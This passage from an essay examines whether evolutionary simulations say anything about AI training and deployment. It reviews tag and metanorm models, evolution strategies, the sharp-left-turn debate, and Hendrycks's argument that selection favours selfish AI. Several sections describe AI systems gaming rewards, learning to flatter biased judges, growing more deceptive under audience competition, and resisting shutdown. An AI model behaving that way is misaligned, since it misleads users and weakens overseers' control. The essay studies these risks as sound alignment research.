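| Small random changes to tags during copying, ties broken at random | 4.0% |
| Help only if the difference in tags is strictly less than the tolerance | 0% |

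The last row shows that cooperation depended on the original rule forcing every agent to help its exact copies. Tolerance can't fall below zero, and two agents with the same tag have a difference of zero, so no mutation could produce an agent that refused to help its copies. Under the strict rule, an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody, and cooperation disappears. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt had raised the same objection in 2002.

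Tolerance, the supposed cause of the cooperation, made little difference in the second row. But if the tie rule lets the current agent keep its place, fixing tolerance at zero eliminates help entirely. Agents that start with different tags and no tolerance never help one another, so presumably all scores stay equal and no tag gets a second copy.

Edmonds and Hales therefore restated the conclusion more narrowly. Cooperation can arise without reciprocity if agents must help others with identical tags and groups of such agents can copy themselves exactly. This is much closer to kin selection among clones than to tolerance of similar strangers.

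### A norm that failed slowly

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod asked whether punishment could sustain a norm against defection. Each of 20 agents has two heritable traits, boldness and vengefulness. A defector gains 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. Each time an agent has an opportunity to defect, the program draws the chance that any other given agent would see the defection, and the agent defects if this chance is below its boldness. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishment takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

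Agents lose points by punishing and gain nothing in return, so vengefulness declines and boldness then rises. Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. A norm against defection became established in all five runs of 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if a population starts with enough vengefulness.

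In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt Axelrod's game and ran it 1,000 times, for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but by the end of the runs it had usually collapsed.

The norm weakens because it prevents most defections. When nearly all agents are timid, vengeful and lenient agents get almost the same scores, so vengefulness can drift. Others are unlikely to see the few defections that still occur, so an agent that sees one and doesn't punish it is unlikely to be caught either. If vengefulness happens to be low when a bold mutant appears, boldness spreads. The inherited goals in Ackley and Littman's simulation decayed in a similar way once behaviour no longer depended on them. Drift also threatens the top rule in Chassang's chains of enforcement.

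Galan and Izquierdo also changed the outcome without running the simulation for longer. When they cut the penalties connected with the metanorm to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. When they filled each place in the next generation with the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen agents, collapse became almost certain in the long run. When they raised the gain from defection from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. A larger gain keeps some boldness in the population, so there are enough visible defections to expose agents that don't punish.

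Galan and Izquierdo's own result also depended on a tie rule. In Axelrod's game, agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies. When nobody defects, all scores are zero and so is the standard deviation, so every agent qualifies. Galan and Izquierdo's program made two copies of each of the 20 agents and deleted 20 of the 40 copies at random, which adds a lot of drift. In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) copied each agent once in this case. The norm then collapsed in 13% of 1,000 runs, compared with the nearly 70% they report for Galan and Izquierdo.

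Whether a collapse after hundreds of thousands of generations matters depends on how much real time a generation represents. If it is a month in which people copy their more successful neighbours, 100 generations are about eight years and a million are about 83,000 years, so Axelrod's short runs could be the relevant ones. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the model does not fix the length of a generation, and that short runs can only show that metanorms delay a collapse. Researchers have to study the long run to learn whether metanorms prevent one.

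### Bigger worlds and better sensors

The size of a simulated world and the agents' senses can also determine which behaviours appear. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied this at Harvard University in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, using populations that reached more than 60,000 agents. A small neural network controls each agent. Agents need water, energy and "biomass", a material they must collect before they can reproduce. They receive no reward and do not learn, so behaviour changes only when parents pass on mutated copies of their networks.

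In one terrain, a beach next to an ocean, some agents wander onto land, fail to find the way back to water and die, leaving their biomass behind. This slowly drains the ocean of biomass, and the population shrinks. Agents that could walk inland, collect the biomass and return would have a rich supply. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and they counted it as present when the free biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran four simulations of each combination below, each lasting two million steps or until extinction.

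| Side of the square world, in cells | With compass: mined | With compass: extinct | Without compass: mined | Without compass: extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Another 192 runs, in worlds of 512 and 128 cells a side, confirmed both effects. Among populations that had not yet started mining, those in the larger world were about 6 times as likely to start at any given time as those in the smaller one, and those with a compass were about 35 times as likely as those without. Populations in the larger world also went extinct at about 1/25 the rate of those in the smaller one.

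Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds simply average out the luck of many small ones by comparing sets of worlds with the same total area and the same total number of starting agents. Agents with a compass mined in all 4 worlds of 512 cells a side and in 15 of 16 worlds of 256, but much less reliably in 64 worlds of 128, which rules out simple averaging. However, the large worlds may have succeeded mainly because each had more chances. A world of 512 cells a side has the area of 16 worlds of 128, and a successful mutant in any part of it can spread to the rest. If each of the 16 parts had only a 25% chance of producing such a mutant, at least one would do so 99% of the time.

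Whether vision made attacks more effective depended on the size of the simulated world, so testing only one size could have been misleading. In an ocean world of 512 cells a side, agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch attacked a third as often as blind agents, but killed about twice as many others per attack. Their populations were also more than twice as large. In worlds of 128 cells a side, blind agents killed slightly more per attack (0.85 agents, compared with 0.78). Bejjani and colleagues suspect that blind agents sometimes get high kill rates because they gather in dense clusters.

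Aaron Walsman, who led the project, explains that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident, so useful behaviours have more time to become established (John, *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, Kempner Institute, Harvard, 2026). *JaxLife* (2024) describes another simulated world in which large-scale patterns emerged only when there were enough agents.

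The absence of a behaviour from a small simulation is weak evidence that selection can't produce it. Many of the language-model populations, including those in the moral-evolution study, started with 8 to 20 members, so a disposition that died out in one of them might survive in a larger population.

### What a model can support

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock describe simulations as opaque thought experiments. A reader can follow each step of an ordinary thought experiment from the assumptions to the conclusion. A simulation's conclusion also follows from its assumptions, but even the programmer may not know which ones produced it. Galan and Izquierdo make a similar point about agent-based models and recommend combining simulations with mathematical analysis. How fully a researcher needs to explain what produced a result depends on what they want to claim.

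Showing that something is possible requires the least evidence. One run is enough, provided that the program works as described and the modeller hasn't built in the result. Ofria's organisms, for example, showed that digital organisms can evolve to stop copying themselves when tested. Riolo's model did not meet the second condition, since its agents could not refuse to help their copies. A proof of possibility also doesn't show how common the outcome is.

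A single case can refute a general claim too, if it meets all the claim's conditions. Galan and Izquierdo's long runs refute the idea that metanorms will prevent defection whenever agents start out vengeful enough. Huberman and Glance's grid full of defectors refutes the claim that cooperators with fixed neighbours always survive, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

Researchers who instead want a mechanism to look for in real systems need to show that the effect disappears when they remove the mechanism and persists when they change incidental details. Waibel's robots are a good example, because sharing rose and fell with relatedness. Tolerance in Riolo's model failed this test. The drift in the metanorms game has better support, since it follows from equal scores and becomes less damaging when programmers reduce random copying. It also suggests looking for norms that agents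 have not had to enforce for a long time. An investigator could stage a violation and see whether any agent still punishes it.

Forecasting takes far more than understanding a mechanism. The modeller has to measure the real system's parameters, know how much time a generation represents, and predict outcomes that weren't used to build the model. Williams's *Lessons Learned on Development and Application of Agent-Based Models* names understanding a mechanism and predicting a system's future as the two typical aims of such models. Success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. Edmonds and colleagues argued in 2019 that a model needs a separate justification for each purpose. Lo and Zhao's model, for example, can identify which quantities matter for whether AI lineages help humans, but it can't forecast whether they will without measured values for those quantities.

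### Checks that a study can run

Most of the problems described here would have come to light with a few checks, none of which requires a new theory.

- Run a neutral control, as the arithmetic-market study did. Bejjani and colleagues varied many settings but did not remove selection. They could do so with a shadow population like the one that Bedau and colleagues built for Echo.

- Repeat the runs. Five successes in five runs look convincing, but a model that fails 45% of the time would still produce them in one case out of 20. It takes 59 successes in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate with the same confidence.

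- Let the runs go on for longer. *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (2026) stopped its simulations of swarms after 150,000 steps, by which point fitness had levelled off. In the metanorms game, this test would have been misleading, because scores stay level while vengefulness drifts. A better test there is to start some runs with the norm in place and others with it already gone. Mutation makes the long-run outcome independent of the start, so if the two sets still differ, the runs are too short. (Without mutation, as *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out, a uniform population never changes, and the starting point matters forever.)

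- Change the update and selection rules. Agents should update together in one version and separately in another, and the modeller should try several ways of choosing parents and breaking ties. If the result holds under only one rule, the researcher needs a reason to think that the real system follows it.

- Ask someone else to rebuild the model from its description. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced Riolo's figures without exposing the tie rule. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, reported that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models had never been replicated by anyone but their original developer. Edmonds and Hales conclude that nobody should trust the results of a simulation until this has happened.

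- Sweep the parameters, in combination where possible. The swarm study ran 3,024 simulations to cover every combination of its chosen settings for field of view, noise, turning angle and number of neighbours. Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions. In Bejjani's worlds of 256 cells a side, all populations with the smallest neural networks went extinct, but in worlds of 512 the same networks consistently evolved mining.

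- State predictions beforehand, including the measure of success and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise a researcher who has tried many settings can pick the one that worked and explain it afterwards. Metoyer's rule for predicting when evolved rewards would fail is an example.

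## Is training an AI system enough like natural selection?

A simulation can pass all of these checks and have no bearing on real AI systems, because companies train language models by gradient descent, not by breeding them. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong the model's output is (the loss), calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

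A result from a simulation might not hold for an AI system trained by gradient descent, for two reasons. Random mutation and selection might change the weights differently from gradient descent, which is a mathematical question. The causes of the result in the simulation might also be missing from training. For example, cooperation spread among Waibel's robots because clones shared an arena, but a model in training has no clones around it.

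### How selection can follow a slope

Evolution strategies are a family of search methods from the 1970s that improve a list of numbers by trying random variations. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train neural networks to walk and to play Atari games. Their program makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights and scores the copies. It then shifts the original network towards the noise that scored well. The method rests on the identity

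$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon]$$

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *ε* is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, *σ* sets the size of the noise, and *F* is the score. The left side is the slope of the noisy copies' average score. The right side contains only scores and noise, so the program can estimate the slope without calculating derivatives.

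Suppose a network has a single weight *θ*, now at 1, and its score is −(*θ* − 3)², which is highest when *θ* is 3. The slope at 1 is 4. If *σ* is 0.1, a copy with *ε* = 1 has a weight of 1.1 and scores −3.61, and a copy with *ε* = −1 has a weight of 0.9 and scores −4.41. Multiplying each score by its *ε* gives −3.61 and 4.41, which average 0.4. Dividing by *σ* gives 4, the correct slope.

This method blends all the copies into one new parent, so it has no competing lineages. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure closer to natural selection. Each step adds a random number with standard deviation *σ* to every weight of one network. If the loss doesn't rise, the program keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, the program keeps it with probability exp(−*w*Δ*U*), where *w* is the intensity of selection.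 For small mutations, each weight *x* then follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{w\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \text{noise}$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *wσ*²/2, plus random noise. Averaging over many independent runs cancels the noise.

The single weight from before shows how well this works. Its loss is (*x* − 3)², it starts at 1, and *w* is 5. For simplicity, suppose every mutation is exactly 0.01 up or down. A step up lowers the loss, so the program always keeps it. A step down raises the loss from 4 to 4.0401, and the program keeps it with probability 0.82. The average move is (0.01 − 0.0082)/2, or about 0.0009. Gradient descent at the matching learning rate would move the weight by 0.001.

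| Size of mutation | Average move under selection | Move under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000099 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

With large mutations, selection no longer matches gradient descent. Gradient descent would overshoot the best value and move the weight to 3.5, while selection can't move it past 1.5 in one step.

The result holds only when mutations are small and outcomes are averaged over runs. The loss must also depend only on the network's own weights, and the networks can't exchange anything. Whitelam and colleagues note that schemes in which networks communicate or change their structure don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Under these conditions, the average over independent mutation runs of a network with 7,489 weights was nearly identical to the outcome of gradient descent.

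### One run is not the average

Developers deploy the result of a single run, not an average of a hundred, and noise can matter a great deal in a single run. If the example had a second weight with no effect on the loss, its slope would always be zero, so gradient descent would never move it. Under mutation and selection, the weight would drift, and after 10,000 mutations of 0.01 it would typically be about 1 away from where it started. The average over many runs doesn't show this because upward and downward drift cancel.

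Drift of this kind wore away the unused goals in Ackley and Littman's world and the vengefulness in Axelrod's metanorms game. Plain gradient descent has no direct counterpart, so those results are weak grounds for expecting a trained model's unused values to decay. (They could still decay for other reasons. Many training programs pull all weights towards zero, and new training can overwrite weights that an old disposition needs.)

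Recent work on language models suggests that the difference is large in practice. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to adjust all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights, with only 30 noisy copies per round. On Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, they reported higher scores than with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers from a model and makes the better ones more likely. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same implementation and found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks.

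| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two groups nearly agree about evolution strategies but disagree about GRPO, so the dispute may be mostly about how well each group set up GRPO.

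The side effects differed much more than the scores. Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tracked an older skill, common-sense reasoning, with the HellaSwag test. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO, which left about 95% of them practically unchanged. This is one older skill in one small model, but the decline looks like the drift in the two-weight example, since the Countdown score didn't measure common-sense reasoning and so didn't protect it.

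A rough calculation supports this reading. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance of the slope estimate grows in proportion to the number of weights, *d*. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the random part of an update is about √(*d*/*n*) times as long as the useful part, where *n* is the number of copies. With 1.5 billion weights and 30 copies, the random part is about 7,000 times as long.

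Larger populations reduce the noise. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per round. They also proved that an update follows the slope only if the mutations to each weight shrink faster than 1/√*d* as the number of weights, *d*, grows. Otherwise, small changes to a billion weights add up to a long step.

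Evolution strategies may also have an advantage when the score is a poor proxy for the intended goal. Qiu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning tended to game the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They explain that evolution strategies maximise the average score of many copies of a model, each with random noise added to its weights. A trick that works only with exactly the right weights does badly on that average, though one that survives the noise would still score well.

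### What training lacks

Even if training worked exactly like natural selection, the causes of a result in the simulations might not exist in training. Whether they do varies from result to result.

Nowak's five mechanisms all need other agents. A single model in training has no relatives or neighbours and belongs to no group that competes with others, so Hamilton's rule and the fixation formula can't be used to predict whether gradient descent will make it cooperative.

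Something like a population does exist inside the model, though, in the form of the different answers it might give. Suppose it gives answer A with probability *x* and answer B otherwise, A earns Δ more reward, and a single number *θ* sets the probability as *x* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*θ*</sup>). Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes *x* at the rate

$$\dot{x} = \Delta\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

In the replicator equation, the rate would be Δ*x*(1 − *x*). The better answer becomes more common under both rules, but gradient ascent is much slower to amplify rare behaviour. When the better answer has a share of 1% rather than 50%, its share grows 25 times more slowly under the replicator equation and about 640 times more slowly under gradient ascent. What a model already does after pretraining should therefore matter a lot.

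Most training also lacks interaction between agents. In the donation game, the average payoff collapsed under selection because each agent's payoff depended on what the others did. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't produce this kind of decline, since small enough steps lower the loss. The problem returns when developers train several models against one another. For example, Wang's agents all stopped cleaning the water in the game Cleanup while they were being trained with reinforcement learning.

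A model in training also doesn't reproduce. Training favors self-copying or avoiding deletion only if the score happens to reward it. The self-copying machines in Ely and Szentes's economy and the lineages in Lo and Zhao's model therefore represent training poorly, though they may fit what happens once companies and users choose which systems to keep running.

Natural selection changes a genome, which then builds a brain that learns. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has many trillions of connections, so genes can't specify in any detail what a person will know or want. They can specify drives and ways of learning. In the experiments on evolved reward functions, evolution likewise shapes the rewards and the agent learns from them. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights that produce the behaviour. A trained network might still develop something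 that works like a goal, but we can't learn whether it will from experiments that supply a separate reward network.

Pretraining on human text mostly weakens the comparison for results about how behaviors originate, such as the reciprocity and deception that evolved from random genes. A language model has already learned about both from that text, so it is more useful to know which of its existing tendencies further training will strengthen.

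The most hopeful difference is that designers choose the objective. In the simulations, agents that helped an outsider fell behind because the outsider's gain of 300 points didn't count towards their fitness. A trainer can add those points to the score, so training can favor care for humans even when it brings the agent no other benefit. But the trainer can only add benefits that someone has measured, so the problem of proxies remains.

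The results on proxies survive the move to gradient descent better than any of the others. In Lande's equation, selection on one trait changes another in proportion to their covariance. Gradient ascent follows an equation of the same form. If training rewards only trait 1, with weight *β*₁, one small step of learning rate *α* changes trait 2 by

$$\Delta z_2 = \alpha\,(\nabla z_2 \cdot \nabla z_1)\,\beta_1$$

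The product in brackets takes the place of the covariance. It is positive if the weight changes that raise trait 1 also tend to raise trait 2, and negative if they tend to lower trait 2. None of this requires reproduction or a population, so rewarding persuasiveness can lower accuracy in a trained model just as it can in a bred population.

### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument comparing natural selection to AI training uses human evolution as its example. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and co-authors, 2019) warned that if a trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal, that goal might differ from the one that training rewarded. In the human case, selection favoured genes that left many copies, but it produced people who care about food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception.

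Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the comparison to sudden gains in ability. Human desires led to many offspring for as long as people lived much as their ancestors had. Then technology advanced too quickly for selection to respond, and following those desires no longer led to as many offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's abilities to make a similar jump, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn", and they expect good behaviour learned before the jump to fail after it.

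Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, each generation learns through billions of small steps, but what it learned is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly changes the traits of the next generation. Once people could hand down much of what they had learned, knowledge built up far faster than genes could change. A training run doesn't wipe the model after every step, so there is no comparable loss of learning to stop.

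In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that the comparison pairs the wrong parts. He distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that edits it. Evolution was the outer algorithm for the human brain, but the brain is itself a learning system. Byrnes therefore compares evolution to the programmers who write an AI's learning rule, and training to what a person learns in one lifetime. If he is right, researchers who want to know how rewards turn into values should study how children grow up.

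Critics of Pope reply that finding one cause of the human jump doesn't show that it was the only possible cause. They add that animals also pass on more than genes, through parental teaching, inherited microbes and structures such as beaver dams, so the line between lost and accumulated learning is less sharp than Pope draws it. Language models also now reason at great length before they answer, which gives them a long inner process between weight updates and brings them somewhat closer to the human case.

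*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the simpler objection that evolution has no goals, so humans can't be misaligned with it. This is true but barely weakens the argument, because one can restate it in terms of a loss function, as the essay acknowledges. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes the bolder reply that intelligence has been a huge success in evolutionary terms. Humans are very numerous, and the fossil record has no ruins left by earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop reproducing. However, humans are the only species known to have become this intelligent, so we can't infer from the lack of ruins how often this ends badly. A large population also doesn't show that people want to spread their genes.

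*The Standard Analogy* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. One speaker expects the goals of a superintelligence to be nothing like its training objective. The other points out that developers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get networks that do them. Both could be right, since a network can do its task reliably in familiar conditions for reasons that lead it to do something else in unfamiliar ones.

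The argument of Hubinger and his co-authors holds as a proof of possibility. Selection on results can produce agents that want something other than what selection measures, and the agents in Singh's experiment that liked opening empty boxes are a second, cleaner example. It gives no estimate of how likely this is in AI training, and there is a specific reason to doubt that the human case is typical. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so no one could have wanted to spread theirs. A pretrained language model does have a concept of what its developers want, and training might attach its goals to that concept. (It also has the concept of a high score, and training might attach its goals to that instead.)

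Pope makes a strong argument against using human history to predict a sudden jump. The argument gives weaker support for the claim that goals will match rewards, since people's values often differ from the rewards that shaped them. For example, someone who took up the piano for praise may keep playing when nobody is listening. Pope also argues that gradient descent gives more control than blind selection because it changes a system's internals directly. Whitelam's result limits this claim, because selection with small mutations moves a system in the same average direction as gradient descent. Gradient descent is more precise, and the thousandfold difference in drift suggests that this advantage can be considerable.

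### When the judge has a bias

Many companies fine-tune their models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) describes this process as a game and applies the replicator equation to it. In this analysis, training leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misalignment if the human judge's choices are biased.

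A minimal version of such a model, simpler than a real training set-up, shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose a model's answers are either honest or flattering, and the judge prefers an honest answer to a flattering one with probability *q*. When the program pairs answers at random and rewards the winners, the share of honest answers changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = (q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,x(1-x)$$

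If the judge prefers an honest answer to a flattering one with probability *q* = 0.55, honest answers grow from 50% to 99% in about 92 units of time. If *q* is 0.45, they fall to 1% in the same time. Careless mistakes by the judge only move *q* towards one half, which slows the training. Training favours flattery only if the judge prefers it more often than not.

The judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the judge picks the honest answer 40% of the time on political questions, which make up a tenth of the total, and 90% of the time on the rest. Honest answers win 85% of comparisons overall, but a model that can recognise political questions will learn to flatter on them, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently on test inputs.

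The replicator equation is a reasonable tool here because the competing types are answers from one model, and gradient ascent pushes their shares in the same direction as the equation does. But the result depends on the bias the modeller gives the judge. Whether real training pushes models towards deception is an empirical question.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience in three tasks: sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two messages for each item, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred.

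In one version of the training, El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred and discarded the rest, a form of truncation selection. In the other version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They prompted the models to stay truthful.

Training made the models slightly better at competing. The trained Llama model beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales comparisons, where 50% would be a tie, and the Qwen model trained with comments beat its untrained version in about 57% of social media comparisons. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged, with results for the two kinds of training separated by a slash (winning messages only / with comments).

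| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in social media | 1.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media | 1.7 | 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 / 5.5 |

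Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which sound more dramatic. The largest, a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, is an increase from 17 posts out of 1,024 to about 49. Two of the three comparisons in their abstract also combine figures from different training runs. For example, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales gain comes from the Llama model trained on winning messages, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise comes from the version trained with comments.

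The pattern fits a correlated response, since the audience chose what it liked and false claims increased as a result. But the link varied in strength and direction. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its win rate hardly changed, and on social media, Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism rose again in every case. On average, though, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. A developer therefore can't assume that a side effect measured with one audience will be the same with another.

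El and Zou measured the rise in harmful content only against the untrained models. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might change how often it embellishes, no matter who picks the examples. A control model fine-tuned on a randomly chosen message from each pair would show how much of the rise comes from the audience's preferences.

Simulated shoppers may also not represent people well, so El and Zou asked human participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience. But they didn't spend any money or receive the product, so they had no chance to punish a false claim. El and Zou expect that real users might do so, which would reduce the harm.

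The experiment is good evidence that selecting for approval can make a trained model less honest as a side effect. It is weaker evidence about values, because El and Zou tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained for, and its false claims could be a habit limited to writing sales pitches. In a 2025 study that El and Zou cite, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and saw harmful or deceptive behaviour outside that area too, but they had picked the bad examples on purpose. A direct test of whether competition can change a model's values would be to train it to please shoppers and then check for deception in tasks that have no audience to win over.

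## Are deployed AI systems themselves subject to natural selection?

Selection can also act on AI systems after training. Developers build several versions of a model and release one. Customers switch from one company's product to another's. Programmers copy a prompt that works, change a line and pass it on, and hobbyists copy, modify and share models whose weights anyone can download. Even though gradient descent may have produced each of these systems, together they form a population in which some variants leave more successors than others.

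### The argument that selfish systems will win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually leads to selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each new system resembles earlier ones. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition if its developers reuse an older model's architecture, data or training environments. Fitness is how widely a system spreads through sales, copying or imitation, and systems clearly differ in this.

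Today's AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions, but so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Chrome attracted users, its rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually gave up on Internet Explorer. Browsers did not become power-seeking as a result, so the argument depends mostly on its second premise.

Hendrycks supports the second premise by considering which traits would help an agent spread. Being useful would help, but so would only seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A company is also less likely to switch off an agent that its daily operations depend on. And an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity, kin selection or group selection would make AI systems altruistic towards humans. The models of cooperation support this doubt for humans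 who can't repay help, reward it or withhold anything the agents need.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. By this definition, a spreadsheet that replaced a bookkeeper was also selfish. Such a broad definition makes the premise easier to accept, but it gives little reason to expect that agents will resist being switched off.

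His historical evidence has a similar gap. Developers moved from transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that are more capable but harder to understand. This shows that developers gave up safety properties for performance, but not that the systems became more self-serving.

### The domestication reply

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) accepts that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argues that the conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dogs satisfy them too, but people bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, often by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

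Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because humans decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. This should put AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit at a disadvantage.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In typical Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate along separate lines of descent. AI developers, by contrast, make large, planned changes, can foresee some of the results, and borrow from one another. Hendrycks ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction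 matters a great deal for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. The outcome depends on what the selectors reward, so they have to explain why a competitive market would reward safety. They point to aviation, where airlines compete for passengers and flying has become much safer because of better engineering, regulation and passengers who care about safety.

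This comparison works only if customers notice failures. A plane crash is public, but a user who gets a flattering or subtly wrong answer may never notice the problem, and may prefer that answer. The arithmetic market in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* had no customers who minded errors, and accuracy collapsed when tokens were costly. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in more ways than a nuclear reactor and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They conclude that this makes safety harder to achieve but gives no reason to expect selfishness.

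### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) studies AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criterion and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment without human control, as it did in Tierra. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral systems. Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how close the ecosystem scenario is.

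Müller and his colleagues see some current methods as moving towards an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them, and tests the results. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his letter to the journal that published their article, Boudry replies that the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that humans chose. He is right that this is breeding, but breeding by test score has all the problems of selecting on a proxy.

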